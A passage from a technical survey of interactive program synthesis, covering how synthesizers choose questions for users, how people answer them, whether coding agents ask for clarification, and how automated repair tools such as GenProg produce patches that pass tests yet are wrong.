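| 2 / 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 bits | 2 |

A question that splits eight candidates 7/1 might identify the program at once, but seven times out of eight it eliminates only one candidate. Questions with more than two possible answers can do better than halving the set, so asking for an output is often more useful than asking whether a proposed output is right.

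The last column gives the worst-case criterion, under which the best question is the one whose least helpful answer leaves the fewest programs. Ji and colleagues call this rule "minimax branch". In their nine-program language, one of the best opening questions is (−1, 1), which divides the programs 4/4/1 and so eliminates at least five. The two criteria usually lead to similar questions, but not always. The 5/1/1/1 question has higher information gain than the 4/4 question, but its least helpful answer leaves five programs rather than four.

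Both criteria weight candidates by probability when some are likelier than others. Suppose one of the eight has a prior probability of 1/2 and the other seven have 1/14 each. A 4/4 question puts the likeliest candidate and three others on one side, with a combined probability of about 0.71, and yields 0.86 bits. The 7/1 question that isolates the likeliest candidate yields one bit, and either answer leaves candidates with a combined probability of 1/2. This question is therefore better than the even split by both criteria, although it was the worst in the table.

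Xiong makes the same point in *交互式程序综合中的问题选择* ("Question selection in interactive program synthesis") with the 1,000 threshold rules. If all the rules are equally likely, the best first question is whether 500 passes. If "x > 0" has a probability of 0.5005 and each of the others 0.0005, the best first question is whether 1 passes, and a yes identifies the rule immediately. With this prior, asking about 1 first and then halving the remaining range takes about six questions on average, compared with about ten for halving from the start.

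Neither criterion guarantees the shortest conversation, because both account only for the next question. A question that divides the candidates well now may leave groups that are hard to divide later. Ji and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues both show that finding the best complete plan is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP.

### Estimating from a sample

Even the one-step calculation is too large to carry out directly. For Ji and colleagues' nine programs and two 32-bit inputs, checking every combination of program, input and answer would take 9 × 2⁹⁶ steps. Their algorithm, SampleSy, draws a sample from the remaining candidates in proportion to their prior probability and applies the worst-case rule to the sample. An SMT solver searches for an input on which no more than t sampled programs agree, and the algorithm lowers t until no such input exists. SampleSy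 does most of its sampling while the user is thinking about her previous answer, which keeps the wait for the next question to about two seconds. It stops only when a solver finds that no two remaining candidates differ on any permitted question.

SampleSy did not need large samples. Limiting it to 20 programs instead of 5,000 raised the number of questions it asked by only 3.6% on program-repair tasks and 0.5% on text tasks.

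Ji and colleagues compared SampleSy with a synthesizer that picks distinguishing inputs at random. They also tested a variant called EpsSy, which accepts a small risk of error to stop sooner. The table gives the average number of questions.

| Method | 16 program-repair tasks | 150 text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random distinguishing inputs | 12.96 | 4.08 |
| SampleSy | 7.38 | 3.46 |
| EpsSy | 6.54 | 2.91 |

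Choosing questions carefully helped most in the longer conversations. On text tasks it saved less than one question on average, partly because random questions already did well.

A poor prior did less harm in choosing questions than it does in ranking programs. When Ji and colleagues gave every program the same probability, SampleSy's average rose from 7.38 to 9.94 questions on repair tasks, still well below random selection, and fell slightly on text tasks, from 3.46 to 3.33. A bad prior makes a ranker return the wrong program, but SampleSy, though it may ask more questions, still reaches the right one as long as that program is among the candidates and the answers are correct.

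### Deciding when to stop

Asking questions until no candidates disagree can mean asking about programs that hardly anyone would want. Xiong gives a case where one candidate has a probability of 0.997 and three others have 0.001 each. Returning the most likely candidate immediately would be wrong 0.3% of the time, and more questions would remove only that small risk.

EpsSy stops early if nearly all the sampled programs behave identically. Otherwise, it tries to refute the program that an existing synthesizer recommends, using questions on which at least half of the sampled rivals disagree with that program, and stops if the program survives enough of them. A wrong recommendation survives each question about half the time, so it survives five about 3% of the time. In the experiments, EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.60% of runs. The theoretical bound on its error assumes that users' intentions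 follow the prior from which it samples, so the bound may not hold if the prior is wrong.

Le and colleagues use the ranking function to decide whether a question is worth asking. Their "hypothesizer" examines the candidate set and generates questions. Each kind of constraint the synthesizer accepts has a matching kind of question. An ordinary example becomes a multiple-choice question about the output for one row. Other questions are about whether the result should have a certain data type or whether the program should use a certain input, and the user can answer yes, no or unknown.

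The hypothesizer gives each question q a disambiguation score:

score(q) = min over answers r of [ max h(P), over candidates P consistent with r ]

Here h is the ranking function. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the best programs that produce them rank at 0.9 and 0.6. The question then scores 0.6. If the second program ranked at only 0.1, the question would score 0.1, because the ranking would already fairly clearly favor the first answer. The hypothesizer asks the highest-scoring question if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise accepts the top-ranked program. For FlashFill, Le and colleagues estimated the scores from 2,000 sampled programs and set the threshold at 0.47, the mean of the scores on their test tasks.

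The score measures how plausible the alternatives are, not how many candidates an answer would eliminate. This spares the user many questions about strange programs. But if the ranker wrongly gives the intended program a very low score, the hypothesizer may never select the question that would reveal the mistake.

On 457 FlashFill tasks, only two conversations ended with a wrong program. In 342 tasks the user gave as many examples as she would have without the questions. Another 90 tasks involved one unnecessary question, 22 involved two, and one involved four. These results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new tasks, since the threshold came from the same tasks.

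Le and colleagues also counted the rows that a user would have to read and verify. Asking the user questions reduced this count in 113 tasks, increased it in 71 and left it unchanged in 273, compared with having her look down the column for the first error and correct it. The comparison understates the saving because it counts the rows that the user without questions reads before finding each error, but omits those she would have to read at the end to learn that no errors remain. In 308 tasks her count is a single row, which assumes that after giving one example she knew the rest of the column was right without reading it.

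The kind of question mattered more when Le and colleagues tested FlashSplit, which divides lines of a log file into fields. A line can have up to 50 fields, so giving even one complete example is laborious. On 77 tasks, users who supplied split points without being asked any questions needed 8.81 inputs on average. Asking whether the line should split at a particular position, one position at a time, reduced the average only to 8.54. Asking the user to confirm a whole set of positions, alternating with examples from the user, reduced it to 6.98, and combining the two kinds of question reduced it to 6.90.

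Tiwari and colleagues measured the effects of stopping too early and too late in a system that searches for "significant inputs", the most informative rows to ask about. The system estimates each row's entropy from a mixture of top-ranked and randomly chosen programs, and stops when the row with the highest entropy no longer separates any of the top-ranked programs. To avoid examining thousands of similar rows, it can group them by the form of the input text, the form of the leading program's output, or both, and consider a few from each group.

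In the evaluation, a question is needless if the current program already gives the right output for it. A question is missed if the system stops with a wrong program and the user has to find an error herself. The table gives totals over 791 text-transformation tasks.

| Method | Needless questions | Missed questions | Tasks solved within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions: the user finds every error | 0 | 4,840 | 109 |
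| Top-ranked programs only, no grouping | 5,049 | 42 | 108 |
| Top-ranked and random programs, no grouping | 5,082 | 3 | 110 |
| Both kinds of program, rows grouped by input | 724 | 158 | 609 |
| Both kinds of program, rows grouped by input and output | 783 | 139 | 597 |
| Both kinds of program, rows grouped by output | 276 | 193 | 690 |

Without grouping, adding random programs to the sample reduced missed questions from 42 to 3, because a sample of top-ranked programs contains only the interpretations that the ranker scores highly. But the system still asked more than six needless questions per task. Grouping rows by output reduced needless questions to about one for every three tasks, but the system then missed 193 questions.

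Tiwari and colleagues consider a missed question generally worse than a needless one, because the user has to look for an error that she may not know exists. Needless questions also irritate users and make them trust the system less. A question may seem needless to the user when her answer only confirms what the current program does, but that answer can still eliminate rival programs.

### What can go wrong after the last question

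The guarantee depends on knowing that no distinguishing input remains. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues could establish this because their programs had no loops and worked on fixed-length strings of bits. For programs in a general-purpose language the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave identically on all inputs. A practical system has to restrict the language, limit the size of the programs, or stop searching after a set time, as Cho and colleagues' selector does. Ji and colleagues limited program size to what their solvers could process within a minute. If a search finds no distinguishing input, the programs may still differ, because a longer search might have found one.

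*CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, has a similar loop without the finite library. An agent must reconstruct a hidden function by choosing inputs, observing the outputs and writing a candidate. It can submit the candidate to a differential-testing oracle, which looks for inputs on which the candidate and the hidden function disagree. The agent can then revise its code. This resembles reverse engineering, where a working version of the target already exists, whereas someone who asks an agent for new software usually has no such function to run.

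In data-cleaning systems, the questions usually come from a fixed dataset. Ji and colleagues' text tasks had 45.8 available inputs on average and at most 400. When the questions run out, the remaining programs agree on those inputs, which is enough for a user who wants to clean one column once, but not if she saves the program and runs it on new data. Suppose every bibliographic note in her file contains exactly one number. "Extract the first number" and "extract the last number" then give the same results on the whole file, so the synthesizer doesn't ask which she means. The choice matters only when a note such as "64-67, 1995" arrives next month, because the two programs extract different numbers from it.

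A misreading shared by all the candidates is harder to detect, because disagreement between candidates prompts the questions. Tiwari and colleagues describe a user who gives the example "12 in" → "12" in a column that also contains "30 cm". Most programs that fit the example would return 30 for that row, so it is unlikely to be a distinguishing input. But the user may want every length in inches, in which case the answer is about 11.8. If the system groups rows by the form of their text, the centimetre rows get their own group, and the system can ask about one of them even though its candidates agree.

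If she answers 11.8, no candidate fits, which shows that the intended program is missing. With yes-or-no outputs, the synthesizer may never detect this. Suppose the user of the threshold rules wants numbers above 499 to pass, and also wants 3 to pass. Halving the range leads to "x > 499" after about ten questions, without ever asking about 3. Her answers can't rule out every candidate, because the synthesizer asks only about inputs on which the candidates disagree, so either answer fits at least one of them. To discover the exception, the synthesizer would have to ask about an input on which its candidates already agree.

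Programs sampled from one language model can also share the model's misreading of a request. If they all implement "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy", they may agree on every input, and the loop will stop without producing a question. Sampling more programs from the same model helps only if some of them implement a different interpretation.

The guarantee also depends on the oracle answering every query correctly, as Jha and Seshia assume. The simulated user in Ji and colleagues' experiments takes a minute per answer and never makes a mistake. That assumption is reasonable when the oracle is a piece of malware running on a test machine, but a person who answers correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten questions. In the basic loop, a single wrong answer permanently eliminates the intended program.

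## What people can answer when the system asks

The form of a synthesizer's question affects how often people answer it wrongly. A user may recognise a correct output but fail to write it herself, or see that a line of code is wrong but be unable to think of an input that exposes the error.

### Comparing results and reading programs

Mayer and colleagues built FlashProg to extract data from text files. The user highlights a few pieces of text, such as authors' names in a bibliography, and the synthesizer highlights what its top-ranked program would extract from the rest of the file. FlashProg's program viewer then describes the program in English and lets the user replace parts of it with alternatives from a list. Its question panel compares the program with up to ten variants, finds the first place where the results differ, and asks which text to highlight. In the bibliography, it might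 ask whether an author's name is "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user can choose one or answer "nothing", and the synthesizer runs again with that answer as a new example.

In the study, 29 people extracted data from a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results and a bioinformatics log. Each person used a different interface for each file: highlighting alone, highlighting with the program viewer, or highlighting with questions. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at 31 places in the files where they expected people would need to be careful.

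People made fewer errors with questions than with highlighting alone (p = 0.01). The evidence that the program viewer reduced errors was weaker (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05), although Mayer and colleagues count it as a significant improvement. They found no significant difference in completion time, or in errors between questions and the program viewer.

Of the 29 participants, 27 (93%) used the question panel when it was available, but only 13 (45%) used the program viewer, and nine of those 13 did not report using its list of alternatives. Editing the program therefore probably explains little of the viewer's apparent benefit. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with the viewer may have looked at the screen longer and caught more errors.

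More than 50 other people started the study but stopped before the last task. The 29 who finished may have been more patient or more comfortable with the software than most, so the 93% may not apply to typical users. Participants were no more willing to trust the finished program on other files after answering questions. That caution was reasonable, since the questions concerned only the file in front of them.

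### Accepting and rejecting parts of a program

A programmer can read a candidate program and may know which part is wrong. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) describes a programmer who wants the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. After three examples, the synthesizer proposes a program that skips the first pair and returns whichever remaining pair comes first alphabetically, which by coincidence is the right answer in all three. The programmer can see that alphabetical order has nothing to do with frequency. But to reject the program by example, she has to think of a string on which it gives the wrong answer, such as "xyzzzy", for which it returns "yz" instead of "zz".

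Peleg and colleagues let the programmer mark the code. She can forbid a sequence of operations, require one, or fix the beginning of the program and let the synthesizer change the rest. The display also shows the value after each operation, which helps a programmer who does not know the language well.

Some of this feedback can't be given through examples. A program could correctly find the most frequent pair, put it in a list by itself, and then take the alphabetical minimum of that list. The last step is pointless, but the program behaves exactly like the one she wants, so no example can eliminate it. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the output, but it may matter a good deal to a programmer who has to maintain the code. Peleg and colleagues mention readability and performance as reasons.

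They tested the method with 32 developers and students, only eight of whom already knew Scala, the language of the programs. One group could give only examples, another could only mark code, and a third could do both. The ranges in the table cover the three tasks, and the last column counts sessions in which the participant accepted a program.

| Feedback allowed | Median seconds per round | Average number of rounds | Correct programs |
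|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71–168 | 2.5–4.5 | 28 of 32 |
| Marks on code only | 50–61 | 10.5–22.1 | 18 of 24 |
| Both | 54–96 | 8.8–8.9 | 24 of 29 |

Participants who marked code finished each round faster but needed more rounds, and total time did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who could either mark code or give examples chose to mark code about two-thirds of the time. Those who could only give examples sometimes became frustrated when an operation they disliked kept reappearing. One said, "it insists on using take(5) no matter what I do".

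Participants who only marked code produced the fewest correct programs. Peleg and colleagues attribute this to their seeing programs run only on the single example that came with the task. Each new example eliminates candidate programs and also gives the user another case on which to watch the next program run. Without new examples, a user can end up with a program that looks sensible but fails on other inputs.

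### Approving tests

TiCoder applies distinguishing inputs to programs written by a language model. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) think a solver cannot feasibly compute such inputs for programs in a general-purpose language like Python, so TiCoder has the model write tests and looks for ones on which the model's programs disagree.

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
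2. The language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks whether the test matches what she wants.
5. She answers yes, no or undefined. The last answer means that the function need not handle that input.
6. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
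7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 up to a set limit, then returns the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

Lahiri's example is the request "Find the shared elements from two lists". Suppose the model writes the three programs below, and the user wants each shared number listed only once.

| Program | Output on [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Output on [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|
| List each shared number once | [2,3] | [2] |
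| Keep every item of the first list that occurs in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| Keep items that match in the same position | [ ] | [2] |

The first test gives [2,3] as the output for the first pair of lists. The user says yes, which eliminates the third program. The second test gives [2,2] as the output for the other pair. She says no, which eliminates the second program and leaves the one she wants. Her "no" means only that [2,2] is wrong, so if another program had returned an empty list for that pair, it would also have remained. A variant of TiCoder therefore asks the user to supply the correct output.

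TiCoder counts the programs that pass each test and the programs that fail it, then scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0. The score ignores programs that crash, so a high-scoring test can still waste a question. In one case, the top-scoring test checked how a function should handle an empty list. Of 80 programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, giving a score of 0.73. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which gave TiCoder no information.

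The user study had 15 participants, six from industry and nine from universities, though Lahiri later described them all as professional developers. Each solved three short Python problems, using a different assistant for each. Each problem had five programs, four of them wrong. The first assistant showed all five. The second asked participants a yes-or-no question about each of two tests and then showed the programs that remained, and the third asked for the tests' outputs instead. Participants then had to identify the correct program, if there was one.

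Participants were right 40% of the time with no questions, 84% with yes-or-no questions (p = 0.001), and 64% when asked to supply outputs. The 64% rate was not significantly different from either of the others. Both kinds of question reduced participants' reported mental effort, and neither significantly changed the time they took.

Correct answers to the tests eliminated only one or two wrong programs, which would raise a random guesser's chance of choosing correctly from 20% to at most 33%. Participants must therefore have gained something else from the tests. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that a concrete case helps people think about what the function should do. One participant without tests struggled to explain what confused her about a problem until she made up a list of numbers.

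The problems were short, beginner-level functions, and the researchers chose tests in advance that they knew would expose some of the wrong programs. Participants could not edit the request or the code. Fakhoury and colleagues say the method may not scale to tests that people find hard to judge, such as those needing an elaborate testing framework. The 84% shows how much well-chosen tests can help with a small function, but not whether a supervisor could judge a large system by approving tests.

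Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated error-free users, whose answers came from each problem's reference solution. On 427 short problems, one version of GPT-4 solved 67.1% in one attempt. One yes-or-no question raised this to 81.6%, and five questions raised it to 83.7%. When the simulated user also supplied the correct output for a rejected test, one question raised it to 84.8%. Supplying outputs worked better than yes-or-no answers for every model in the simulation, because a full output eliminates more programs, but real people did worse when they had to supply outputs.

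In one problem, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the test "[1,2,4,6] gives 0" correctly approved it. When participants had to write the output themselves, half wrote 3, overlooking that 0 was missing too. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might also have approved "3" if TiCoder had proposed it, so the result doesn't show that people reliably catch mistakes in a proposed answer.

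### Choosing between descriptions of behaviour

Writing an output by hand is even harder for the table-editing and photo-editing tasks that some synthesizers handle. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Socrates, a system that instead asks users multiple-choice questions about what the program should do in a described situation.

In one example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo to show what she wants. She is the only person smiling in it, the only blonde and the person furthest to the left, so several rules fit her edit. Socrates describes an imaginary photo and asks who should remain unblurred. In this photo, Alice is blonde and smiling but not on the far left, X is on the far left and smiling but not blonde, and Y is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left.

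| Rule that fits Alice's example | Unblurred in the imaginary photo |
|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice |
| Blur everyone who is not smiling | Alice and X |
| Blur everyone who is not blonde | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone except the person on the far left | X |

The first three results are options, and the fourth falls under "none of the above". Alice can answer even if her collection has no such photo.

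Formally, a question consists of a condition on the input, φ, and several possible conditions on the output, ψ₁ to ψₖ. Every candidate program must satisfy exactly one of the output conditions whenever φ holds. Socrates looks for a question that is both informative and easy to read:

score = 1 − (largest share of candidates that any answer would leave) − λ × complexity

Complexity depends on the length of the conditions, and λ sets its weight. Apart from the complexity penalty, this is the worst-case rule that SampleSy uses. Finding the best question directly is too slow, so Socrates first chooses a short condition φ under which many pairs of programs behave differently. It then groups the programs by what they do when φ holds and merges the groups into a few options of similar size. A language model translates the result into English. No software checks the translation, but Barnaby and colleagues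 consider the risk of error negligible because the conditions come from a small vocabulary.

With simulated users who always answered correctly, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks, which covered tables, nested JSON data, photo editing and image search. On the tables and JSON tasks, SampleSy found it 77.5% of the time. Most of SampleSy's failures came from candidate programs that gave the same output on every available input but differed on others. Socrates avoids this by asking users about a whole class of inputs. Its guarantee is limited because it analyses loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions and because the initial candidates must include the intended program, as they always did in these tests.

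Barnaby and colleagues then had 18 computer science students answer questions from Socrates and from earlier systems that ask for outputs.

| Type of task | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, giving the output |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The mistakes in written outputs were mostly ordinary slips. One student counted two messages to an address that had received three. Another left out an item that had no ID number, when the program should have listed it with an empty value. In an image search task, a student missed a bicycle that was partly hidden in the background. Multiple choice removes much of this clerical work, but a wrong choice doesn't show what the person misunderstood.

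### When an answer is wrong

Socrates needed between four and six questions on average, depending on the type of task. If errors are independent, even a user with 88.5% accuracy has only a 61% chance of answering four questions correctly, and a user with 64.1% accuracy has a 17% chance. Barnaby and colleagues assumed that every answer is correct, both in their proof that Socrates finds the intended program and in their simulations.

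TiCoder has the same weakness. After a wrong answer, it discards every correct program, so the best a participant could then do was say that none of the remaining programs was right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a question. Skipping gives up some information but avoids the risk of discarding the intended program because of a wrong guess.

Some synthesizers tolerate wrong examples by treating them as evidence instead of absolute requirements. Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data*, use a loss function to measure how far a program's output is from the recorded one. In a simple version, the synthesizer returns the program that minimises

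loss(P(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(P(xₘ), yₘ) + λ × size(P)

The synthesizer can now choose a program that contradicts one example if it fits the others well. The simplest loss is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they differ. With this loss, the synthesizer ignores any information left in a corrupted output, and in Handa and Rinard's experiments it always needed at least one correct example and usually more. With a loss that counts the character edits between two strings, the synthesizer can use an output with a typo, because "Cambrige" is much closer to "Cambridge" than to "Boston". According to *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Datasets using Abstraction Refinement Based Optimization* (2021), a synthesizer with a suitable loss can sometimes recover the right program even when every example contains an error.

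The loss has to match the kind of error. In the 2020 experiments, the edit-counting loss did worse on outputs with deleted characters than a loss designed for deletions. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (2021) gives conditions under which the synthesizer converges on the hidden program as the number of noisy examples grows. Neural synthesizers tend to handle noise better than those that search by logic, as *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) notes, but purely neural ones do not guarantee correctness.

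Noise tolerance conflicts with asking as few questions as possible. Suppose a user wants "x > 499" from the 1,000 threshold rules, which run from "x > 0" to "x > 999". The synthesizer asks whether 500 passes, and she correctly says yes. It then asks whether 250 passes, and she says yes by mistake. Every later question is about a number below 250. She correctly answers no each time, and the synthesizer arrives at "x > 249". That rule fits all her answers, while the rule she wants contradicts one of them, so a loss function would also choose the wrong rule.

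The synthesizer can discover the mistake only by asking questions that seem unnecessary, and an efficient series of questions leaves out almost all of them. If it asks about 400, she says no, and no rule fits every answer. "x > 249" and "x > 499" each contradict one. If it also asks about 450, she says no again, and now "x > 249" contradicts two answers while "x > 499" still contradicts only one. Several other rules fit as well as "x > 499", so the synthesizer has to keep asking, but it is at least searching in the right range.

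Extra questions help less when the user misunderstands something. The participants who overlooked the missing 0 might well make the same mistake on the next list, and a synthesizer that averages over their answers would become more confident in the wrong function. This may not be a failure outside an experiment. Researchers assigned the participants' goals, so some wrong answers came from misreading someone else's instructions, whereas a real user who consistently answers 3 may want 3. But a person who miscounts the messages in a table has made a mistake by her own standards.

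### Whether coding agents ask

These systems ask questions because their designers programmed them to. A coding agent usually has to decide for itself whether a request is clear enough to act on, and it may not have written several candidate programs whose differences in behavior would reveal a gap in the request.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. A language model rewrote each issue with less detail. The agents worked in three settings: with the full issue, with the shortened issue and no one to ask, and with the shortened issue and a simulated user. The simulated user was another language model that had the full issue and the locations of the files to change. When an answer was not in that material, the simulated user replied that it did not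 have the information.

Agents rarely asked questions unless their instructions told them to. When they were required to interact, every model solved more issues than it did with the shortened text alone, by up to 74%. Asking recovered much of the missing information, but no model performed as well as it did with the full issue text. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with that text, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

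Recognising that something was missing was harder. Of the six models, only Claude Sonnet 4 (89%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) were notably accurate at distinguishing complete issues from shortened ones. Changing the prompt helped only a little. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current agents may well do better. The gaps in the shortened issues should have been easier to notice than those in most naturally incomplete issues, which are less vague because they tend to include some code or an error message.

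A model can also ask a question and make poor use of the answer. Qwen 3 Coder solved 55% of issues when it did not obtain the locations of the relevant files and 52% when it did. After receiving them, it often searched the code again and found the same files itself. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 38% without the locations and 60% with them, but it obtained them in only 9% of issues, and those issues may not have been typical.

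Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions are worth asking. They removed different kinds of information from issues, and the success rate of an agent that could not ask for clarification fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar details had the strongest association with success, followed by guidance on how to implement the change. Details of the software version and environment were seldom missing but also had a comparatively strong association, while descriptions of the expected behaviour had a weaker one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only suggestive, but it makes sense for debugging because an error message can lead an agent straight to the faulty file.

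A useful question must also be one the user can answer. A user can probably copy a web address from an error message, but she is unlikely to know the internal state of a cache. The researchers counted a question as answerable if its answer appeared in the full issue but not in the shortened one. They found that asking more questions often did not improve the success rate and sometimes lowered it, because irrelevant answers cluttered the agent's information.

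They then trained a small model, CLARITI, with rewards for questions that were relevant, answerable and not repetitive. CLARITI generated an average of 3.0 questions per issue, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The agent solved about 37% of issues when given answers to either model's questions, which was 88% of its success rate with complete issues. All the questions came before the agent began work, so the experiment does not cover ambiguities that appear only once the agent has read the code or tried a solution.

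Other benchmarks use similar methods. *ClarEval* (2026) creates three versions of each of 750 clear programming problems, each ambiguous in a different way, for instance because it leaves out the overall goal. This gives 2,250 test cases. *SLR-Eval* (2026) instead tests whether agents can find and correct flaws in the specification.

When researchers remove details from a clear request, they know the right answer, but the user becomes unusually easy to question. The simulated users in *Ambig-SWE* and *Asking What Matters* could consult a complete description of the problem. A real user may not yet have decided whether "remove duplicates" should keep one copy, and may decide only after seeing what each option does to her own list.

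## Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

Programmers who want a tool to fix their software usually already have a test suite, and few would want to answer a synthesizer's questions as well. Automated program repair uses only the test suite. A repair tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and searches for a patch (a change to the code) that makes the program pass them all.

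A patch is plausible if the patched program passes every available test, and correct if the program does what the programmer intended. A plausible but incorrect patch overfits the tests. In program synthesis terms, the test suite is the specification and the plausible patches are the candidate set.

Researchers who count correct patches need a stand-in for the programmer's intent. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on judging patches automatically, follows a common convention and calls a patch correct if it behaves the same as the developer's own fix. This convention is a little strict because a developer's code can contain incidental choices unrelated to the bug, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. Comparing the text of two patches is stricter still. In one study that paper cites, 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently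 from the developers' patches.

### GenProg and the patches that delete

GenProg, the best-known early repair tool, searches for patches by imitating evolution.

1. It runs the tests and notes which statements execute when a test fails. These are the places it may change.
2. It creates a population of random patches. Each one deletes code at such a place or inserts code copied from elsewhere in the same program.
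3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and scores the patch by a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It selects patches at random, favouring those with high scores, and combines and mutates them to form the next population.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a patch passes every test or time runs out, then removes any changes that a successful patch does not need.

Copying code from the same program makes some sense because programs are repetitive, and a programmer who forgot a check in one function may well have written it in another.

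GenProg's developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, along with patches from two related tools, RSRepair and AE. Of GenProg's 414 reported patches, only 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. The table counts defects rather than patches because a tool can produce several patches for one defect.

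| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported patches failed the tests that were supposed to have validated them. Qi and colleagues traced this to weak proxies, their term for checks of some easier property than correct output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error, so a patched program could produce the wrong image and pass. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. A bad patch could crash the script, and GenProg recorded the crash as a pass because it read only part of the exit code.

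Even the plausible patches were mostly useless as repairs. Of GenProg's 110, 104 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block of code, or to inserting a single "return" or "exit" that skips what follows. Qi and colleagues found that these patches commonly involved a feature whose only test was the one that exposed the bug. Deleting the feature's code made that test pass without causing any other test to fail.

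Some of the deletions were dangerous. One libtiff defect was a faulty integer overflow check, and the patches removed the check. This reopened a known security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to do standard tasks such as decompressing a file.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the evolutionary search contributed. Kali ranks statements by how likely they are to be involved in the bug. For each of the top 500, it tries making a condition always true or always false, inserting a "return", or deleting the statement. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, at least as many as any of the other tools.

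Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches for the defects it had patched incorrectly. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on those defects. It produced 13 new patches for two of them, all plausible but wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to expose these patches, GenProg produced no more patches.

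One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained few correct patches. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's. Better tests could not have fixed this, because they only remove wrong patches from the candidates. Qi and colleagues also suggest that the tests gave the search little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so a nearly correct patch scored no better than the unpatched program.

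The same test suites had worked well enough for the programs' human developers. A developer who breaks a feature to make one test pass knows she has broken it, even if no test fails. Qi and colleagues conclude that a suite that is adequate for people, who understand what the software is for, can be inadequate for a tool that has only the tests.

### Separate tests for building and judging

Qi and colleagues judged patches by reading them and writing new tests for them. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used a method closer to machine learning, in which one set of data trains a model and another evaluates it. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework. Each program had two independent test suites of six to ten tests. The course instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. A tool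 called KLEE generated nearly all of the other by analysing a model solution to find tests that would together execute every branch of its code.

Smith and colleagues gave GenProg and RSRepair (under its original name, TrpAutoRepair) the instructor's tests and held back the KLEE tests to judge the patches. Each tool patched more than half of the programs. By construction, every patch passed all the tests used to build it. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the KLEE tests.

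Patches built with a larger share of the instructor's tests did better on the held-out tests, although the relationship was not strong. The origin of the tests had a large effect. Patches built with the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests.

One homework program, which should return the median of three numbers, shows how this can happen. One student's version was nearly right but gave no answer when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. Using the KLEE tests, GenProg produced a patch that includes the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". The table compares the program before and after the patch.

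| Input | Correct median | Student's program | With GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (used to build the patch) | 1 | No answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 (held out) | 6 | No answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Only one of the six KLEE tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. The rule therefore fits all the information available to GenProg. Three of the other tests repeat a number, which makes them easy to pass. The "repaired" program fails two of the instructor's seven tests, one more than the student's original program.

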